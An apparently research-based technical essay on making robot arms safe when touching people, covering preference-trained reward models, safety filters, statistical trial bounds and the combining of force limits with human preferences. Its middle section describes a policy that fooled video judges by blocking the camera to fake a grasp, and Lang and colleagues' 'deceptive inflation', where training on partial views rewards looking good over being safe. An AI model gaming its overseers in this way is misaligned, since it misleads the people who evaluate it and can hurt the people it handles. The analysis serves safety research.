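A large panel gives a reliable average of how safe a robot's movement feels, but that feeling may not match the risk. Suppose one robot arm swings quickly towards a person and stops 30 centimetres away, while another moves slowly and pins the person's hand against a table. The first may look more alarming on video, so a reward based on how safe the robot looks could favour the slow arm, even though it is more dangerous.

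Perceived safety still matters because someone who is startled may pull a hand into the path of the gripper, and people may refuse to work with a robot that frightens them. A designer can measure it separately from physical safety by asking "did this feel safe?" and comparing the answers with the recorded force and distance.

### What the camera leaves out

Some harms are hard to judge because the recording doesn't show them. Song and colleagues left one of the comfort measures out of their analysis, partly because comfort is hard to assess by eye. Contact force and pressure are also hard to assess this way. A near miss can also happen outside the frame, such as when the robot's elbow passes close to the person's face while the camera is pointed at the palm.

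Training can reinforce a behavior that human judges misread. In a 2017 simulation, a robot learned to place itself between the object and the camera instead of grasping the object, and the people watching the video mistook this for a grasp. The reward model had learned from their mistake, so predicting their labels more accurately wouldn't have corrected the error.

Wan and colleagues also describe tests in which people judge videos of robot runs generated by a world model. These are harder to judge because the person has to decide both whether the robot succeeded in the video and whether the real run would have ended the same way. If the video shows a firm grasp where the real object would have slipped, the policy gets credit for a success it wouldn't have had.

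### Training on what the judge believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when judges see only part of a run. Their argument goes like this:

1. The robot produces a run $s$, and the judge sees a recording $o$ of it.
2. Several different runs could have produced that recording. The judge assigns each possible run $s'$ a probability $B(s'\mid o)$.
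3. The judge compares recordings by their average value under those beliefs, with the usual Bradley–Terry randomness.
4. The reward model learns from these choices as if the judge had seen everything, and the policy maximises the result.

With unlimited labels, and if a run always produces the same recording, the reward model learns the apparent value

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o)\,G(s')$$

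up to a constant, where $G$ is the true value. The policy therefore learns to produce runs that look good to the judge.

In the palm task, suppose that a quick pick-up looks the same on video whether the gripper presses gently or hard. The robot can also work slowly and hold the gripper so that the judge can see it barely touches the skin. With invented values for each run, the judge's expectations change the result:

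| Run | True value | Apparent value if the judge thinks 90% of quick pick-ups are gentle | Apparent value if the judge thinks 70% are gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and gentle | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Quick and hard | −12 | 6 | 2 |
| Slow and visibly gentle | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A trusting judge prefers the two quick pick-ups and can't tell them apart. If pressing hard makes the grasp even slightly more reliable, training will favour the hard press, although it is the worst of the three. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy scores better by making the judge overestimate it more, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

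A suspicious judge prefers the slow run, which avoids the hard press but wastes time. The quick and gentle run was better, but the judge gives the robot too little credit for it. The researchers call it overjustification when a policy gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating it. They prove that the learned policy must show at least one of these two faults if training on partial recordings leads to a policy that isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the judge.

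Lang and colleagues tested whether a designer can correct for what the judge can't see. They used four very small simulated problems in which a software assistant could hide error messages or produce unnecessarily long logs, and they built the simulated judge's known beliefs into the reward model. This produced the best policy in three of the four problems, while standard training failed in all four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the labels didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

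The palm task has the same difficulty. With the trusting judge, the labels show only that quick pick-ups are worth 6 on average. Values of 8 for a gentle press and −12 for a hard one give that average, but so do 5 for gentle and 15 for hard. The second set would train the robot to press hard. More labels of the same kind can't rule it out, even if the designer knows exactly what the judge believes.

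### Giving judges more to go on

Extra cameras would probably have exposed the false grasp, and they can bring near misses into view, but judges may not notice what the cameras show. Sun and colleagues gave their judges six camera images, playback and a magnifier, and people still missed visible hazards. Waymo's raters could also skip ahead in the recording to see what other road users did next. This helps them spot near misses, but it gives them knowledge the car didn't have, so they may mark down a reasonable decision that happened to turn out badly.

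A force trace beside the video would let judges tell the gentle pick-up from the hard one, but they would need to know how 60 newtons affects a palm. If they simply apply the 50-newton limit, a program could do it more cheaply and consistently. The trace might help more with harms that have no agreed limit, such as the screw thread dragging across the skin at 4 newtons, because judges could connect the movement in the video with how long the contact lasted. Wan and colleagues describe an existing method, reward sketching, in which a person draws a curve of the robot's progress along the video's timeline. A similar curve for discomfort could show which moment was bad.

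More information can also make a judge worse. Song and colleagues tried giving their vision-language model additional scores, exact coordinates, or paths drawn onto the camera images, but each of these versions was less reliable than the simpler one they chose. People may respond differently, so a team that adds a force trace should test whether it improves its judges' answers.

Giving judges full information for every label may be too expensive. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements based on partial recordings with fewer based on full information. For the palm task, judges could compare most runs on video alone and a few using video, force data and several camera angles.

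The person whose hand the robot touches has information that no camera provides. The people who took the bottle in the handover study by Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee gave this kind of feedback. Someone holding out a hand can report a scrape or pinch that an observer would miss, but might not notice the robot's elbow passing behind their head.

Feedback from people's own bodies is hard to collect for serious harm, where it matters most. Letting a partly trained robot hit people thousands of times to collect labels would be unsafe, and even the Mainz pain study stopped at the onset of pain. A reward model trained on this feedback would therefore have many examples of mild discomfort and almost none of serious harm.

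## What can be guaranteed, and by which part of the system?

A force reading or a human label can't rule out an injury if it only enters the robot's reward. What an engineer can guarantee depends on which part of the system enforces the limit, and on what has to be true for that part to work. The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest:

| Where the limit acts | What it guarantees | What has to hold | Does the source of the signal matter? |
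|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing | | It changes what the robot learns, but neither source gives a guarantee |
| Constraint in training | A cap on the average cost | Training has converged, and conditions stay the same | Yes, because the cap applies to the cost used in training, which may be a network's estimate |
| Trials of the finished policy | An upper bound on the failure rate, at a stated confidence | The trials are independent and resemble later use | Only for deciding which trials count as failures |
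| Safety filter | The limit holds in every run | The filter's model of the robot and its surroundings is right | Only for the limit inside the filter |

### Penalties and constraints

A penalty can't guarantee that a policy avoids violations, because a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it. This is true whether the penalty comes from a force sensor or a reward model. Making the penalty very large doesn't solve the problem. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) tried a high penalty for collisions between a simulated arm and a person working beside it, and training did not improve.

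A constraint caps the average cost, which says little about a single run. If a cost $C$ is never negative and its average is at most $d$, then

$$P(C\ge k)\le\frac{d}{k}$$

In the simulated Goal task, where the limit is 20 collisions, a policy could meet the constraint even if one run in 15 had 300 collisions.

If the robot trains on a cost $\hat C$ that a network learned from labels, its true average cost is

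$$J_C(\pi)=J_{\hat C}(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[C(\tau)-\hat C(\tau)\big]$$

Training to convergence controls only the first term. The second term is the network's average error on the final policy's own runs, and training can increase it by favouring runs whose cost the network underestimates. This is how a robot on the Goal task could roughly meet its learned limit while its true cost was 35 per cent too high, an excess that longer training would not have fixed.

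A measured cost can also be wrong, for instance if the simulated hand is softer than a real one. But an engineer can measure the error by driving the robot against an instrument, while a team that learned its cost from labels usually has no true value to compare it with.

### What 360 handovers can show

Mulkana and colleagues tested ContactRL with a safety filter on a real arm, which took objects from the palms of 12 people. Each person held five objects in two hand positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The wrist sensor never recorded more than 10 newtons, and 95 per cent of the handovers stayed under 7 newtons.

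If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 360 trials the bound is 0.83 per cent, so the result is compatible with up to one handover in 120 exceeding the 50-newton limit.

These trials weren't independent, though. Someone who holds a hand stiffly probably does so in all 30 of their trials, so each later trial adds less information than the first. Mulkana and colleagues found notable differences in force between participants. A standard correction divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's trials. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 360 trials to the equivalent of 92 and raises the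 bound to 3.2 per cent. In the extreme case, where the robot is either always safe or always unsafe with a given person, there are only 12 observations, and the arm could be unsafe for up to 22 per cent of people. The published test statistics are consistent with eight participants rather than twelve, which would weaken the evidence further if the other four are missing from the analysis.

The conditions were also favourable. The researchers told participants to act cautiously, and some participants moved their hands slightly to help the gripper finish the pick-up. The sensor took a reading every 4 milliseconds, so it could miss a sharp peak between readings.

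The highest reading was only a fifth of the limit, which is reassuring about ordinary handovers, and counting failures discards this information. But a rare fault, such as a camera losing track of the hand, could produce a force unlike any of the other 360, and a curve fitted to gentle contacts would not predict it.

Showing a very low failure rate takes many trials. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, mention "five nines", or 99.999 per cent reliability, as a level that testing can't feasibly establish. By the formula above, establishing it would take about 300,000 handovers without a failure. At ten seconds each, that is about 35 days of continuous testing, which the team would have to repeat after retraining the policy.

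The bound doesn't depend on how the robot learned, so testing can establish it for a policy trained on preference labels as well as for one trained on force measurements. It does require observers to recognise failures, though. If they notice only half of them, the bound for 360 independent trials doubles to 1.7 per cent.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past runs to set a threshold that the next run will probably respect, without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution. For peak force it works like this:

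1. The engineer collects $n$ runs from the finished policy and sorts their peak forces.
2. To allow an error rate of $\delta$, the engineer takes the value in position $(n+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
3. The next run then stays within the threshold with a probability of at least $1-\delta$.

If the new run comes from the same pool as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. After 360 handovers, the chance that the next one sets a new record is therefore at most 1 in 361, or 0.28 per cent.

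The 0.28 per cent figure is lower than the earlier 0.83 per cent, but it is a weaker kind of claim because it is an average over all the sets of 360 handovers that the engineer might have collected. An engineer who happened to collect an unusually gentle set will see the record broken more often than that.

The assumption that old and new runs come from the same pool, called exchangeability, fails if the policy trains against the calibrated check. Suppose a network predicts peak force from video, and in 95 per cent of held-out runs its prediction is at most 10 newtons too low. An engineer then trains the arm to keep the predicted force under 40 newtons, expecting the true force to stay under 50 in 95 per cent of runs. Training favours runs with low predictions, including those where the network is 30 newtons too low. Such runs were rare in the held-out set, but the trained policy may produce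 them often. Wan and colleagues identify this as a general problem with training a policy against its verifier. It arises whether the network learned from force readings or from people's labels.

The simplest remedy is to stop training, collect new runs from the final policy and calibrate again. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the old runs according to how likely the new policy is to produce them, and keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Reweighting can't help with behaviour that the old policy never showed, because there are no runs of it to reweight. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that this method controls risk only in expectation, so a particular deployed policy can still exceed the limit if results vary a lot.

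A guarantee may also cover only one type of error. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes an alarm calibrated on successful runs. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, at most one successful run in 20 sets off a false alarm, but this does not limit how many failures the alarm misses. Limiting missed failures in the same way would require a set of failed runs, which would involve injuries if the robot touches people.

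### Control barrier functions

One common kind of safety filter uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit. The filter uses a model of the robot to work out how a command would change $h$, and it allows the command only if

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that satisfies the condition. As $h$ shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall further. It can never drop below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which is always above zero, so a robot that starts safe stays safe.

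ContactRL's filter limits kinetic energy to 0.30 joules:

$$h=0.30-\tfrac12 m v^2,\qquad m=0.93\text{ kg}$$

If $\alpha$ is 10 per second, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s has 0.18 joules left and may accelerate at up to 4 m/s². At 0.79 m/s, it has only 0.01 joules left and may accelerate at up to 0.13 m/s². It can never go faster than $\sqrt{2\times0.30/0.93} = 0.80$ m/s. In practice, the filter can simply scale any faster command down to that speed and keep its direction.

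Mulkana and colleagues added the filter because the policy alone still produced occasional bursts of speed in simulation when they made its actions random. But on the real arm, only half of 30 test reaches ended within a centimetre of the target, which they attribute partly to the filter suppressing small corrections near the target and partly to differences between the simulator and the robot.

### Does 0.30 joules mean less than 50 newtons?

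Mulkana and colleagues state that the energy limit keeps the contact force under 50 newtons. Whether it does depends on how stiff the contact is, which their filter doesn't take into account. In the spring model behind the ISO speed limits, a hand that can't move absorbs all of the arm's kinetic energy $E$, and the peak force is

$$F=\sqrt{2kE}$$

With 0.30 joules, the force stays under 50 newtons only if the stiffness $k$ is below about 4.2 newtons per millimetre. The standard's value for a hand is 75, about 18 times as stiff. With that value the same formula gives these forces at the filter's top speed of 0.80 m/s:

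| Situation | Peak force |
|---|---|
| Free hand weighing 0.6 kg | 133 N |
| Hand held still | 212 N |
| Hand held still, effective robot mass of 3 kg | 381 N |

The last row matters because 0.93 kilograms is low for an arm and gripper together. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) argues for using the reflected mass, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact in the direction of the blow, and which changes with the arm's pose. If it were 3 kilograms, the arm would have 0.97 joules of kinetic energy at top speed, more than three times the budget, and the force on a trapped hand would exceed even the standard's impact limit of 280 newtons.

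The filter would have to cap the speed at 0.19 m/s instead of 0.80 m/s to keep the force on a trapped hand under 50 newtons, given the standard's stiffness and the original mass.

The 360 handovers don't contradict this. In the same model, a force of 10 newtons on a free hand corresponds to a contact speed of about 6 centimetres per second. The policy had presumably slowed the arm well before contact, so the trials provide some evidence about the policy but very little about what would happen if only the filter restrained the arm.

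The filter would also let an arm that has pinned a hand to a table keep pushing as hard as its motors allow. The arm is hardly moving, so it has almost no kinetic energy, and lowering the energy budget wouldn't prevent this.

### Stopping before a person arrives

A barrier function constrains the command at each instant. A reachability check looks further ahead and computes everywhere the robot and the person could be until the robot has stopped. Thumm and Althoff built a filter of this kind for an arm at a workbench:

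1. Five times a second, the policy proposes a new target for the arm's joints.
2. The filter plans the motion towards it, followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path that ends in a complete stop.
3. From the person's measured position, it computes all the space their body could reach before the arm has stopped, assuming that no joint moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. It computes the space that the arm would sweep in the same time.
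5. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm carries on for the next 4 milliseconds. If they do, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. At every later step it either has a new braking manoeuvre that passed the check or still has the previous one. It can therefore always stop before a person reaches it.

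Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s towards a hand and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 0.25 seconds and 12.5 centimetres to stop, and in that time the hand could move 50 centimetres towards it. The arm must therefore start braking when the gap is about 63 centimetres. At half the speed, 28 centimetres is enough, so the arm can work closer to people if it slows down.

In simulation with recorded human motion, the policy had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of runs without a filter and in none with it. Both versions reached their goals about 65 per cent of the time. In a second task, the person stood directly in the arm's path. Late in training, the unfiltered arm still hit the person in about a quarter of runs, and it never learned to reach the goal. The filtered arm learned to go round the person. Because collisions ended a run, the filter also gave the policy more experience to learn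 from.

The filter doesn't prevent every contact. In about 10 per cent of the runs in the first task, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm. The guarantee also depends on the person's speed, on a known limit to the error in their measured position, and on the arm following its planned path exactly.

This filter would be useless for taking a screw out of someone's palm, because it stops the arm before any contact. Thumm and colleagues' later version allows contact if the energy of the part of the arm that would touch the person is below the threshold for that area of the body. It uses a lower threshold unless it can rule out clamping, for example because the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or because the arm is moving away from the table. In their experiments, the arm stayed within the energy thresholds and worked faster than with earlier methods.

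The new version needs more assumptions. The engineer has to supply a map of every surface that could trap someone, and the person must not actively move into a painful contact. It covers only the first impact, so a separate reaction has to deal with a continuing push. Its proof also holds only if people move at no more than 1.6 m/s, while the first version allowed for 2 m/s, although both papers take their figure from the same standard.

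### When a neural network does the checking

For complicated robots, researchers sometimes train a neural network to represent the barrier function. The theorem applies to the exact function, not the network's approximation. Wan and colleagues describe one such filter, PNCBF, but their experiments leave out the separate step that would verify the network. Other researchers have proved a version of the theorem that tolerates a small error, and they provide measures for checking a learned function against it.

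Verifying a network means proving something about its output for every possible input in a given range, and current tools can do this only for small networks. Corsi and colleagues therefore split the robot's policy in two. A large model takes in the images and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines these numbers with readings from a few safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner, and outputs the action. The verifier examines only the small network and searches for regions where its actions are safe whatever numbers it receives from the large model, so even a hallucinated obstacle or instruction can't cause an unsafe action there. Outside those regions, a run-time filter checks the action.

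The verifier works by sampling, so its result is probabilistic. With a stated confidence, the share of steps that violate the safety rule is at most

$$\rho\,\bar d\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the certified share of all possible inputs, $\rho$ is the largest fraction of that region that the verifier may have certified wrongly, and $\bar d$ shows how strongly the robot concentrates on its most frequent inputs. If $\rho$ is 0.1 per cent, $\mu$ is 90 per cent and the robot visits some inputs 20 times as often as it would if it visited all of them equally, the bound is 1.8 per cent. The filtered policies had no violations in any of the test environments, but these were navigation tasks, where a distance sensor covers the danger. To apply the method to a hand, the engineer would need a sensor for whatever hurts it.

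### Limits learned from a person's corrections

Some limits are hard to write down, such as how far a moving robot may tilt a watering pot before it spills. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, prove that a robot can learn such a limit from a bounded number of corrections. Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Each plan $\xi$ has to satisfy

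$$\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le0$$

The designer chooses the features $\phi$, for example functions of the gripper's position, and the robot has to find the weights $\theta$. It starts with a range of possible weights and plans with those near the middle. When the person nudges it, say upwards, it discards the weights under which that nudge would be a mistake and those under which the current plan would already be unsafe. The second step provides information about where the limit lies, which ordinary comparisons between two runs don't contain.

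Each correction removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the remaining volume. If $V$ is the volume of the starting range, $\rho$ the radius of a ball of weights that would all satisfy the person, and $\tau_r$ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions, the robot needs at most

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\rho^r/V\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

corrections. In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, each between −6 and 2, and a radius of 0.02, this comes to 16. (The paper prints 17.28, apparently because it leaves out the factor $\pi$.) The robot needed about 12 on average. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, so a limit with many features could take far more.

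The proof rests on three assumptions about the person:

- Corrections point in the right direction on average, given both the task and the person's idea of safety.
- The person makes them while the robot is still within the limit.
- The right weights lie inside the starting range. If they don't, a second theorem shows that the robot's guess drifts to the edge of the range, so the program can report that something is wrong.

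Fifteen people used the method to teach the limit. In each of two simulated games, they succeeded in 89.3 per cent of attempts, with about 16 corrections. With a real arm that poured water while moving, they succeeded in 84.0 per cent of attempts, with about seven corrections. Success with the real arm meant that more than 50 grams of water ended up in the sink, so that success rate isn't a direct measure of safety.

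Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure, because a wrong correction can make the program permanently discard the right weights. The learned limit was also accurate only where people had corrected the robot. In one game, a drone had to fly through a gate towards targets above it, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The program learned that edge well but barely learned the bottom one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target lower down.

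The theorem bounds the number of corrections before the robot's limit matches the person's. It doesn't bound the number of violations during that process, so the researchers provide an emergency stop. It also can't show that the person's idea of a safe limit would prevent an injury. For a harm that can be measured, it is still safer to use a limit from pain or injury data in a filter.

### What a safety assessment examines

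The proofs above cover a model of the robot, but a safety assessment has to cover the physical machine, including its sensors, computers, motors and power supply. *Physical AI* recommends identifying how faults could lead to harm, then causing those faults on purpose, for instance by overexposing the camera, delaying commands, dropping network messages, overheating the processor or cutting the power. Assessors then measure how quickly the robot detects the fault and whether it reaches an acceptable state, neither of which can be inferred from a high success rate in normal operation.

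Safety guarantees depend on the whole system, including its timing. A controller that should update every 10 milliseconds may occasionally take 100, and in that time an arm moving at ContactRL's top speed travels 8 centimetres. The proof for ContactRL's filter does not cover late commands.

The protective functions should also be independent of the policy. If the same camera image causes errors in both the policy and the safety filter, the filter adds little protection. The right response to a fault depends on the machine, since cutting the power may make a robot arm drop its load.

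*Physical AI* names ISO 12100 for assessing the risks of machinery and ISO 13849-1 for the safety-related parts of control systems. ISO 13482 and ISO 10218-1 add requirements for personal care robots and industrial robots, but none of these standards is a general certificate for robots that learn. The developers should keep a release record that lists the hardware and software versions, the policy, the permitted operating conditions, the remaining risks and anything that was not tested.

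A new payload, a repaired part or an updated policy can invalidate that record. If a team retrains the arm on new preference labels, it has to repeat the trials, because the old ones tested a different policy. A filter whose proof doesn't depend on the policy can stay as it is if the arm, gripper and sensors haven't changed.

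## How can measurements and preferences be combined?

A safety filter can stop a robot arm from pressing too hard on a palm, but many gentle pick-ups remain, and some of them are slow, clumsy or unpleasant. People can judge which pick-ups are better. The simplest way to use both signals is to add them into one reward, but then a high preference score can offset a violated limit.

### Adding the signals or putting the limit first

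Suppose a reward model has learned from people who watched videos of the palm task. They liked quick pick-ups and couldn't see the force. The designer adds the model's score to a penalty of 0.1 points for each newton above 50:

| Run | Peak force | Time | Preference score | Force penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and gentle | 20 N | 6 s | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Quick and hard | 70 N | 2 s | 5 | −2 | 3 |

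The sum favours the hard press. Doubling the penalty reverses the result for this pair, but a 70-newton run with a preference score of 7 would win even with the doubled penalty. Applying the 50-newton limit first excludes the hard press whatever its score, and preferences then decide only among runs that stay under the limit.

A sum can give the same ranking if the preference score is bounded. With scores between −5 and 5, a fixed penalty of 11 for any violation puts every violating run below every permitted one. But training maximises an average over many runs. If a faster approach adds 0.2 points to every run but breaks the limit in 1 per cent of them, the penalty lowers the average by only 0.11 points, so the average still rises. The designer therefore also has to use a constraint or a filter to restrict how often the policy breaks the limit.

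Putting safety first also requires a threshold. Without one, the designer would rank runs by force and use preference labels only to break ties, so a run at 9.9 newtons would always rank above one at 10.0. Exact ties almost never happen, so the labels would have almost no effect.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) shows how a learned term can undo a written one. The method starts with a simple reward and adds a correction trained on preferences. In one test, a language model wrote a starting reward for a walking robot that penalised speeds above 1 m/s, although walking faster was not a mistake in that task. The correction had to cancel part of this reward before it could help. Cancelling it was useful because the written term was wrong, but a correction trained on preferences from people who can't see force could cancel a force penalty in the same way.

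### Preferences that cannot overrule a limit

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) build the ordering into the score itself in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*. They start from the margins of signal temporal logic, which are negative when a run breaks a requirement. Each margin gets a positive weight, and for two requirements that must both hold the score is

$$r=\min(w_1r_1,\;w_2r_2)$$

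The program chooses the weights that rank as many pairs of runs as possible in the order the person preferred. A positive weight can't change a margin's sign, so a run that meets every requirement always scores above a run that breaks one. If someone prefers an unsafe run to a safe one, no weights can fit that label.

Suppose the palm task has a limit of 50 newtons and a time limit of 5 seconds, and each margin is divided by its limit:

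| Run | Force margin | Time margin | Score with equal weights | Score with time weighted 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N, 4.5 s | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 35 N, 2 s | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 60 N, 1 s | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The weights decide which of the two permitted runs is better, but the 60-newton run comes last either way. (A larger weight on time makes time matter less here, because the score depends on the smallest weighted margin.)

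The guarantee covers the whole list of requirements, which causes a problem when the list includes both safety and task requirements. A gentle pick-up that takes 30 seconds has a time margin of −5, so it breaks a requirement, as the 60-newton press does. With equal weights, it ranks below the press. A designer who wants harmless failures to rank above harmful successes has to put the safety requirements in a separate formula and apply it first.

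Karagulle and colleagues tested the method on a simple robot navigation task and on Formula 1 race data. The proof about the ranking would also apply to a robot that touches people, but nobody appears to have tested whether the weights capture what people like about being touched.

### When preferences move the limit

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used preferences to decide how cautious a safety filter should be. Their four-legged robot had to walk between obstacles, with a control barrier function to keep it clear of them. The filter had four settings:

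- $\alpha$ controls how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe region.
- $\varphi$ adds a margin for disturbances, such as legs that don't follow the commanded speed exactly.
- $a$ and $b$ add a margin for errors in the measured positions of the obstacles.

In each round the robot tried three combinations. The user said which runs were better and labelled each one safe or unsafe. From these answers the program estimated how much the user would like other combinations, and it avoided those it predicted the user would label unsafe. The experiment had 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, or 120 runs in all.

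Cosner and colleagues also calculated worst-case values for $a$ and $b$. With these, the simulated robot was safe but made no progress towards its goal. With the settings the user preferred, it got through with what the paper calls "only minor safety violations". The worst-case value of $b$ was 0.485, but the search went no higher than 0.05, so no combination it covered met the proof's requirements. Tuning by preference therefore relaxed the guarantee. That may be reasonable for a slow robot near a box, but less so for a robot arm near someone's face.

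It may be safer to let people choose $\alpha$ for comfort while engineers set the other margins from measured errors. If the filter's model is exact, any positive $\alpha$ keeps the robot within the limit, and a smaller value only makes it slow down earlier. In ContactRL's energy filter, for example, lowering $\alpha$ from 10 to 2 per second would cut the permitted acceleration at 0.5 m/s from 4 to 0.8 m/s² and leave the top speed unchanged. This division is a design suggestion; Cosner and colleagues tuned all four settings together.

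### Preferences stated in newtons

People differ in how they like to be touched, and a sensor can check a preferred range of force. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) use such ranges in *Assistax*, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm scratches, washes or feeds a person, brushes their teeth or lifts their arm. By default, the simulated person likes forces of 1.5 to 3.5 newtons and speeds of 0.06 to 0.14 m/s. Each person also has weights for how much force and speed matter. The robot earns the full preference reward inside the range. Outside it, the reward is multiplied by

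$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the measured force or speed, $c$ is the middle of the range and $w$ is half its width. The program adds the result to the task reward.

With the default range, the robot receives 32 per cent of the force reward at 4 newtons, 4 per cent at 5 newtons and practically nothing at 10, so pressing with 300 newtons lowers the reward no further. In the washing task, the robot is also rewarded for each spot it touches with the sponge, however hard it presses. A preferred range describes comfort, so a robot used with real people would need a separate limit to prevent injury.

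With physical units, the policy can take the ranges as an input and adjust to a new person without retraining. Hinckeldey and colleagues tested this by training a robot with five simulated people and trying it on 625 others. They made the test hard by choosing the five who cared most about speed. The robot did significantly worse with the new people, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to their preferences despite receiving them as inputs. The gap shrank considerably when training included more people or people chosen at random.

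A program drew these preferences at random, so the study doesn't show that real people can state them. Few people know whether they would prefer 2 or 4 newtons of force on the palm. The robot could press gently at several known forces while the person says which are comfortable. The designer would then keep the resulting range below the safety limit, even for someone who asks for a firmer touch.

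### Where there is no sensor or rule

Some requests don't correspond to an existing measurement. A person might say "move farther from the stove", an example from *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024). With such a comment, the person specifies what should change and in which direction.

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a person's comments into reward code, and trains the robot with that code. Across 116 preferences, the average success rate was 87 per cent, and people were satisfied with 86 per cent of the results. Most of the comments were about the task, such as pushing a ball with a spinning motion. The results are therefore evidence that comments can be turned into working rewards, but they do not show that those rewards prevent harm.

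The code can also be wrong in ways the person who commented wouldn't see. In one case, the language model placed a target 10 centimetres too high, and the robot kept trying to pick up an apple without lowering its gripper far enough. The reward code had almost no access to earlier moments in a run, so Srivastava and colleagues excluded requests such as "pause above the ball, then continue down". A rule against scraping the palm twice would need access to those earlier moments.

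A vision-language model can score danger from camera images, but the results so far are mixed. In the driving experiments by Tetteh and Fleming, adding CLIP's scores reduced the rate of catastrophic runs in the hardest setting, which had dense traffic. The rate hardly changed in the middle setting and rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest. Some of the gain in dense traffic may have come from less active driving. With CLIP, 29 per cent of runs had no violations but earned very little reward, compared with 5 per cent without it.

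Tetteh and Fleming also checked up to 40 steps before each collision in the racing task and found that CLIP's danger score was, on average, lower then than at other times. Even if the score had risen before collisions, their training method would have lost the warning, because it averaged scores over a whole batch of runs before adjusting the penalty for violations. These findings correct their earlier claim in *Seeing Before Colliding*. For now, such scores are more safely used to pick out recordings for people to review.

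### The palm handover from start to finish

No one seems to have published a test of a complete procedure for combining physical measurements and preference labels in a task like the palm handover. The procedure below is based on experiments where they exist, and the rest of it is design advice.

The engineer starts with the harms that have a limit. ContactRL allowed 50 newtons, but a screw tip of 0.1 cm² reaches the palm's pressure limit at 26 newtons, so a force limit of 25 newtons is more suitable. The spring model then gives a speed limit of about 0.09 m/s for an arm with an effective mass of 0.93 kilograms and a hand that can't move away.

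| What could go wrong | Limit | How the system applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing too hard | 25 N | Constraint in training, and the arm backs off at run time |
| Hitting the hand | 0.09 m/s near the hand | Safety filter |
| Pinning the hand | Release within half a second | Separate run-time reaction |
| Elbow touching the head or body | No contact | Check on the arm's planned path |
| Scraping, hesitating, startling the person | None agreed | People's answers |

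Before collecting any labels, the engineer checks that the arm can do the task within these limits. ContactRL's gentle handovers on the real arm suggest that it can.

The person holding out a hand then reports whether anything hurt, scraped or pinched, and whether any movement was alarming. Observers watch pairs of recordings and say whether each run was safe. If both were safe, they say which they prefer and why. Asking about safety before preference made the car safer in the simulated race by Kazantzidis and colleagues, and at the pace of that study 500 pairs would take a little over an hour. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason for separate questions: a single better-or-worse label merges competing kinds of quality into one ambiguous signal.

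Observers see both runs at normal speed, from one camera on the palm and another on the whole arm, with a force curve below the video. The screen doesn't show whether the run passed the limits, because observers might copy that result. The pairs should also vary force and duration separately. If every gentle run is also slow, the labels can't show whether people preferred the lower force or the longer duration.

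Nobody should be put in danger to record a hard press, so the team can film hard contacts against an instrumented dummy hand or make them in a simulator. Kazantzidis and colleagues had a person drive in a learned simulator for a few minutes, which produced unsafe examples without risk. Observers label the team's clips only as safe or unsafe, and the team uses the labels to find out what the observers overlook.

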